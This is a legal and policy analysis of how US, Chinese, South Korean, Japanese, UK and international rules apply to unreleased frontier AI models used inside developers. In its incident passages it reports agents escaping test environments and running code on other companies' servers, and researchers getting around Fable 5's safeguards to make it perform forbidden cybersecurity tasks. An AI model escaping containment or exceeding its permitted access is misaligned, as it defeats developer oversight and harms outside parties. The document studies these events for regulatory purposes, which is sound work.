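Federal law has no counterpart to SB 53. No federal statute requires a company to register before training a frontier model, assess the model's risks or report on its internal use. In 2026 the executive branch set up a voluntary testing scheme and issued one binding order, under export-control law. Congress has considered several bills that go further. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would cover internal use more thoroughly than the state laws do.

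### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use.

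The order covers models based on their abilities, whether or not they have been released, and it allows developers to ask about models still under development. The only abilities it mentions are cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was very good at automating AI research but mediocre at hacking, although such a model might worry critics of internal deployment more.

The government's access can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That is earlier than a test before public launch, but the start date still depends on a planned release, so there is no start date if the developer plans none. For Mythos Preview, which went to partners on 7 April, access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model.

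The order sets no consequence for declining. It also states that Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the president would have needed authority from an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to impose such a requirement lawfully.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the AI framework was complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then presented the framework to companies on 4 August, but Axios reported that only participants would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which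 models it covers.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on press reports and unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined those terms. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. A mix of administration officials runs the review, and companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. If these reports are right, testing comes well after internal use begins, because companies' staff use snapshots of a model long before it is ready to launch.

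During the review, submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would be the only federal scheme to restrict internal use before release, though only for 30 days and with the company's consent. The phrase could also mean only that staff may not use the copy under review but can keep using others.

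The order also moved testing away from the agency with the most extensive public record of doing it. In May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models under such agreements. Under the order, Commerce is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

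### The export-control order on Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the administration restricted access to two Anthropic models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company said other released models could already do what the researchers had shown.

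The Commerce Department lifted the order on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and supply Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately.

The order matters for private development because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even within a single American office. In principle, Commerce could therefore apply them to a model that hasn't been released. But this would be a clumsy way to control internal use, because a company knows its employees' nationalities and could exclude the foreign ones while American engineers kept using the same dangerous model.

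The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the export order implicitly threatened every developer. Conner wrote both this article and the October one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

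They have a good case on release, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product for 19 days will probably not refuse a request. But the Center's account mentions no request that OpenAI stop using GPT-5.6 itself while its customers waited. The informal system controls when outsiders get a model but has barely restricted the developer's own use.

### Bills that begin at release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part. Enforcement would depend mainly on release, so a company that plans to keep its model private would have much less reason to cooperate than one that plans to release it.

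The strongest power in a Senate draft from September 2026 also applies at release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty might apply during development, since design comes before release, but it is unclear whether an internal research agent would count as a product.

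Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat, are negotiating a federal AI bill. They had not published its text by mid-September. Their main dispute is over who runs the tests of AI models, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators have not made public to what extent.

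### The Great American AI Act draft

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework covering "both internal and external deployment decisions" and hire a government-licensed verifier to check it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as in California. The draft would protect employees who report violations and give CAISI $100 million a year.

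In exchange, the bill would displace every state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law on disclosing training data, among those the bill would "federalize".

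The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the next version of the bill moved toward both.

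### The FRONTIER Act's duties before release

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of the earlier draft without the sections on the workforce and research. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "deploy" much as SB 53 does, as making a model available to a third party. Most of the bill's duties do not use the word, so the bill is less focused on releases than the definition alone suggests.

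| Trigger | Duty | Who owes it | Comparison with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | File a disclosure statement each year and pay a fee | Large developers | No registration |
| Deciding whether to use a model internally | Review the risk assessment and safeguards, as the framework describes | Large developers | Only for "extensive" internal use |
| Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Send the government a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The developer can set another schedule alone |
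| Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Similar |
| Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Report it within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 15 days |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. "Large" developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

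The FRONTIER Act would close some gaps in California's SB 53 through small changes of wording. A company could not avoid the review by arguing that its internal use was not "extensive". SB 53 calls for a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, while the FRONTIER Act calls for a summary of "an assessment", which implies that the company must make one. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and would have to review each developer report. California sets no such minimum, and its officials must review incident reports but not internal-use summaries.

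Other wording in the bill is weaker. The ban on misleading statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in its public transparency report, so it would not apply to the internal-use summaries. The general federal law against lying to a government agency would fill much of that gap. The bill also drops the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to contradict a company's account of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

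The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a model used only by its own staff never enters commerce. The argument has some basis, because the Supreme Court has read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", for instance in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001). But it is weak for a company whose engineers use the model to build products sold nationwide. The bill's repeated references to internal use would also make little sense if the bill never covered such use.

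### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would require reports of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and of "loss of control of such model", even if no one is killed or injured. SB 53's requirement of death or injury largely kept the Hugging Face breach outside its reporting rules.

The bill does not define loss of control, but the term's ordinary meaning surely includes agents that escape an isolated test environment and run code on another company's servers. OpenAI would have had to report such an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The form includes a question about whether the incident is associated with internal use. Anthropic's three incidents are harder to classify because its models were carrying out an assigned hacking exercise through an internet connection that Anthropic did not know they had. A company could call that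 a mistake in setting up the test and deny that it had lost control.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Each day of a violation counts separately and carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so a ten-day delay could cost up to $10 million. In California, the maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

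As introduced, the bill has no rule on how securely a developer must isolate a model during tests. It leaves this to each company's framework and to whatever minimum the Under Secretary sets. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language in response to the breach, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

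The bill requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own framework, much as Illinois does. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill expressly extends the verifier's work to catastrophic risks from internal use.

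A verifier would report at least every six months, as follows:

1. It sends its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. The developer sends the government a report with that opinion within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

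If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the verifier must report again within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These requirements come closer than any of the state laws to continuous supervision of unreleased models, and they suit a model that changes every week better than a single test before launch would.

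The standard is permissive. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million, and on a simple calculation any larger expected benefit would justify using it. The bill does not say whose benefits count. The benefits of a released model are spread among many users, but most of the benefits of an internal model go to the company at first, while outsiders bear much of the risk.

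The bill penalises a developer for not hiring a verifier, denying the verifier access or filing a misleading report, but not for failing to meet the standard. A company that received a bad assessment and submitted an inadequate plan would still have complied with the reporting rules, so the government would need some other ground for acting.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that government should provide independent assurance at first, because no private market for it exists yet. The lack of a market matters under the bill because the duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. The duty would therefore never begin if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

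### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law grants this power. The Secretary could stop a training run, bar one team from using a model, or allow its use only with particular safeguards.

The process starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

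Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order. By comparison, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it.

The bill defines "imminent" unusually broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of sufficiently large harm. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster would be years away. A court might still insist on something closer to the word's ordinary meaning, given how drastic the power is. Penalties run up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations carry up to 10 years in prison.

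The section also limits the government. No federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to publish its final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. This resembles the Atlantic Council's proposal after the Fable 5 shutdown, although its article recommended notice within 48 hours and expiry of orders after 30 days. But the limit on using other authority would not necessarily have prevented that shutdown, because an official could have said that the order addressed a security weakness rather than a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

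The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The department could order developers to take emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

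### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act replaces the earlier draft's broad preemption with a ban on state rules about catastrophic risk in three areas: disclosure by developers, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the preemption in the earlier draft.

The federal ban would remove most of what SB 53 does. Some of the recommendations that Governor Newsom's administration published in November might survive, because an emergency shutdown power is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. A company could still argue in court that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal scheme. Minimum safety standards and a limit on AI that designs its own successors also seem to fall outside the ban. The ban would cover mandatory independent testing and any requirement to register or get approval before training.

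It is unclear whether the bill would displace laws already in force. States could not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations". "Enforce" suggests existing laws are included, but "new" suggests they are not.

If the bill preempts existing state laws, California's duties could end before the federal ones begin. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. For up to six months, a company might not have to tell any government about an escaped model. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties start.

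### Progress in Congress

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Displaces rules in three areas, with no expiry | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws, extent unpublished | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

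The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers clear rules and protect against catastrophic risk. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills early attempts to address some of the critical issues.

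Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September. Trahan and Representative Don Beyer were still urging House leaders to act in the middle of that month, according to the title of *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Obernolte's narrower bill, which would write CAISI into law, got further. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

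### Cases A, C and D

The executive order places no requirements on a developer whose staff use an unreleased model to build its successor (case A). The developer may ask the NSA whether either model is covered, and may submit the successor shortly before launch, after staff have finished using the older model to build it. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to apply its framework before using the older model and to report on the risks every quarter.

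An emergency order against the older model would also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. This provision fits case A well if the older model produced training data for its successor, but less well if it wrote the software that ran the training, because the successor did not learn from that software. The Secretary would then have to name the successor in the order and show that it was dangerous too.

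The executive order was written for restricted access (case C). The government can examine the model before the partners get it and help choose the partners. The FRONTIER Act would treat a partner's use of a model on its own software as deployment, which normally requires a public report. But if the partners have confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and postpone publication until it first deploys the model without those obligations. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with newer models instead of releasing it generally, so a report on it might never have become public. Officials would have more information about such a model than they do now, although the public could have less.

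The developer that sells nothing (case D) can ignore the executive order, because the order's timing is counted back from a release and this developer has none. It would probably not be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending. However, the bill does not define gross revenue. If interest on investors' money counted, a well-funded company without sales might still pass $50 million over three years.

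The bill would require even smaller developers to report critical safety incidents and, unlike the three state laws, would fine them for failing to do so. The Secretary could also stop their training or internal use of models in an emergency. But the bill would not require anyone to inspect these companies beforehand, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from the developer's own incident report, an employee or an intelligence agency.

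## China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and state-run development

China, South Korea and Japan have AI rules in force, while the United Kingdom relies mainly on agreements with developers. South Korea's law is closest to SB 53 because it attaches safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. China's 2023 rules expressly exclude private development, but the country's proposed export controls would apply to an unreleased model if its owner tried to transfer it abroad.

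| Country | Instrument | Trigger | Does it cover a model used only inside its developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Offering a service to the public | No |
| China | Draft export controls, with registration since October 2026 | Transferring listed technology abroad, or a foreign takeover of its owner | Only for the transfer or takeover |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Providing AI, plus a compute threshold for the safety duties | Arguable if the developer also sells AI; otherwise no |
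| Japan | AI promotion law, 2025 | None | Yes, but with no enforceable safety duties |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | None | Only if the developer agrees |

### China's rules for public services

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), excludes companies and research bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology without providing it to the public. The exclusion covers use as well as research, so a Chinese developer does not need to show that its engineers are only testing a model, as it might have to in Europe.

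The wording is less clear for a company that sells one model and keeps a better one to itself. It could mean that a company loses the exclusion once it has offered any service to the public. The private model would still fall outside the measures, because the same article limits them to the use of AI to provide services to the public.

Once a service is public, its provider has some duties that cover work done before release. It must have trained the model on data from lawful sources, and inspectors can ask it to explain that data and its algorithms. It must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft would have required the assessment for every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

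In practice, developers of public chatbots prepare the filing before launch, and hundreds of services have completed it. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The tests mostly check for forbidden political content, discrimination, infringements of rights and similar faults in the model's output. The regulator would learn little from them about whether a coding agent could sabotage its successor's training.

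A preview for vetted partners (case C) is harder to classify. The measures count access through a programming interface as providing a service, but a few companies under contract are not obviously "the public". A Chinese developer that gave a model only to banks for security work would have a good argument that it did not have to file.

### Later Chinese measures

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention and security supervision, but does not create detailed duties for companies. The legislature included a general AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

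The ethics rules of April 2026 are more relevant to private development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued them on a trial basis, and that China's ethics review system makes institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work. The draft of August 2025 applied to AI research and technology development that could pose ethical risks, including risks to life, health and public order. Under that wording, research alone could trigger a review, so a company could need one for a model it never meant to release.

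Of China's rules, these are the most likely to impose a duty on developers during private development, but they rely mainly on self-review, much like a frontier AI framework under SB 53. The draft required outside experts to repeat the review for certain projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. A developer could dispute whether an internal research agent fits that description.

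China added rules on ethics, agents and humanlike AI in July. Zhao summarises their shared principle in *China's new AI rules*: AI should assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Public comments closed on 15 November. The announcement, 商务部 (2026), also requires exporters to register before they transfer any of the proposed technologies. This requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list takes effect. A company must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner.

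A magazine article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the proposed thresholds. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft would also require a licence for models of any size trained on "important data", and would ban exports of models trained on the state's more sensitive "core data".

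The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to be exempt because anyone can already download them. ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold but gets no exemption because it is closed. The draft applies most clearly to powerful models that nobody outside the company has seen, and a developer can remove a model from the controls by publishing it, which is the opposite of how most AI law works.

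That control applies only to exports. If engineers in Hangzhou use an unreleased model to build its successor (case A), they export nothing, so the list places no obligations on them. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Letting foreigners use a model through an app or programming interface does not count. A Chinese company's staff in Singapore could presumably use an unreleased model on servers in Beijing without a licence.

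The foreign-owner trigger matters more for a developer that sells nothing (case D). The ministries could require registration from such a company if a foreign firm bought it, even if no copy of the model left the country. 荣 connects the new rules to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December. China's investment-review office ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

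Exporters must register details including who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what price. These details would help officials track a model abroad, but the announcement does not call for evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities. Registration seems to have been quick for at least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Within a week of the announcement, the account said both companies had completed registration.

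Chinese officials may have considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that authorities discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The October draft is milder because it does not restrict remote access. Even the stricter limits would have controlled who could use a model abroad, not what its developer did with it in China.

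### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. The decree limits these duties to systems that also use the most advanced technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said no existing model met these conditions.

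A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. The Act does not tie these duties to a launch, and a lifecycle normally includes development. A company that waited until release to look for risks would therefore have trouble showing that it complied.

However, the duties fall only on an "AI business operator", and the Act counts a developer as one only if it develops AI and provides it. A company that trains a frontier model and provides nothing (case D) falls outside this definition, so it owes no risk assessment however large its training run is. A literal reading favours covering a Korean company that sells older models and uses a new one internally (case A), because the company is already an operator and the safety duties apply to any system above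 the threshold. The company could argue that it is an operator only with regard to the AI it provides, but this argument is weaker because the article on safety does not require the system itself to be on offer.

Foreign developers have a better defence. The Act applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and a model that only engineers in San Francisco use has no obvious effect on either. The model might come under the Act once it launches in Korea, and the ministry could then ask how its developer managed risks during development.

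Enforcement in South Korea is light. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it, but the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), far less than California's $1 million maximum. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A formal order to stop a violation could still matter to a company that sells to the Korean government.

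### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's 2025 law promotes the research, development and use of AI. It puts the prime minister in charge of a national AI strategy office and requires the government to prepare a basic plan and guidelines. Because the law covers research and development, it applies whether or not a model has been released. But companies have only a general duty to cooperate with government policy and face no penalty for refusing.

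The government can study cases in which improper AI development or use has harmed people's rights, and then advise companies. In theory, it could do this after an unreleased model broke into another company's computers (case B), but it could not use the law to demand the model, order a stop to the tests or fine the developer.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, although the Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Most of the government's knowledge of unreleased models comes from the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests them with the developers' consent. In late 2024, it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches.

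Voluntary testing lets the institute examine models that many laws would not yet cover. But the developer decides which model to offer, when, and how much access to give. It also has less to gain from testing a model it does not plan to launch, since a good result would not reassure any customers. The institute cannot compel access or stop a company from using a model that performs badly.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a broader law in a private member's bill that he reintroduced in March 2025. It would create an AI authority and require any business that "develops, deploys or uses" AI to appoint a responsible officer and accept independent audits. That wording would cover internal use, whether or not a model had been released or placed on the market. But private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support, and they lapse at the end of a parliamentary session.

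Two other British measures can affect a private developer. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires an investor to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that works on certain kinds of AI, including AI for cybersecurity. Much like China's foreign-owner trigger, this requirement applies even if the company has no product on sale. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres, including those that a company runs only for itself. It aims to keep services secure and running, so inspectors would focus more on a data centre's defences than on the model being trained there.

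### Models built for defence ministries

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. Under Recital 24, a system with both a military and a civilian purpose stays within the Act, and a military system comes under the Act if someone starts using it for civilian work or ordinary policing.

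The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, although the research exclusion in Article 2(6) covers both. A European company that trained a new frontier model and sold it only to a defence ministry would be making a commercial sale in the Union. On a literal reading, it would therefore have placed a model on the market and would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. But the paragraph containing the exclusion preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. A court would probably exempt a model that a member state had commissioned for its own defence, but it would have less reason to exempt one that a company had developed on its own initiative and hoped to sell to several governments.

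If the company adapts a model it already sells to the public, the original model remains under the Act, and only the military system built on it is excluded. That system would also lose the exclusion if the company's engineers used it to write code for civilian products, because its use would no longer be exclusively military.

Where the exclusion applies, the Act requires no notification, risk assessment or incident report. The ministry can still set safety conditions in its contract, and it has good reason to want a weapon or intelligence tool that follows orders. But it both buys the model and supervises its development, and it can keep a bad test result secret. If the model escaped during development and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could not rely on the Act's duties, though it could still rely on other laws.

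California's exclusions are narrower. SB 53 does not exempt a company for selling to the Pentagon, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer need not assess what might happen when the armed forces lawfully use its model, but it must still consider whether its own staff could lose control of the model before delivery. SB 53 also yields to conflicting federal contracts, so a secrecy clause could keep some of the developer's assessment from the state.

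South Korea's Act excludes AI used only for defence or national security. China's draft export list would ban the export of high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who describes the list as a way to prevent the spread of such technology. The list does not set safety standards for these agents inside China.

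A government may also train a model itself. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a health ministry that built its own system would not be exempt merely because it was part of the state. In the United States, federal agencies are largely immune from state regulation unless Congress consents to it. If a federal laboratory trained a frontier model with its own staff, California generally could not fine it under SB 53 without that consent. The federal testing framework is voluntary, so the laboratory would not have to follow that either.

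### International commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level.

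The text does not mention internal deployment, but its promises about development cover much of it, since a company that must stop developing a model can hardly keep using it to build the next one. However, each company sets its own level of intolerable risk, and the commitments are voluntary. They become legally binding only if a developer copies them into a frontier AI framework that a law such as SB 53 requires it to follow.

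Later summits added little on this point. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. At the New Delhi summit a year later, companies voluntarily committed to sharing data about how people use AI and to testing models in more languages, both of which concern models that already have users.

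The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding on states that ratify it. It does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to national security activities. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception suits case B better than the EU's rule on real-world testing, because it depends on what the test could do to other people. However, a company would have duties only under the national law that a state used to implement the treaty, and a break-in that exposed only a firm's source code might not affect human rights.

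The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Either government could use such a channel to warn the other about an escaped research model, but it would first have to hear about the escape from the developer or find out for itself.

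## General law that applies whether or not a model is released

Tort, computer-crime, data-protection and securities law apply to AI developers as they do to other companies. None of these laws defines a frontier model, and a developer's obligations under them rarely depend on whether it has released one. The laws differ mainly in what a court or regulator can do before harm occurs.

| Law | Trigger | Use before harm occurs |
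|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes damage | Mostly deterrence |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Physical harm from an unusually dangerous activity | Mostly deterrence |
| Computer-intrusion law | Intentional or knowing access without permission | Mostly deterrence |
| California's nuisance and unfair-competition law | A threat to the public, or an unlawful or unfair business practice | A court can order a company to stop |
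| EU data protection law | Processing personal data, including for training | Compulsory risk assessment; regulators can halt the processing |
| US securities law | Offering shares to the public | Disclosure to investors |

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. If an unreleased agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result, the patient can sue just as if the agent had been on sale. The main dispute would be whether the developer took reasonable precautions against a foreseeable escape.

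After the summer's incidents, a developer will find it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will increasingly expect companies using AI agents to have reasonable protections. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat a model's unexpected behaviour as evidence of poor safeguards.

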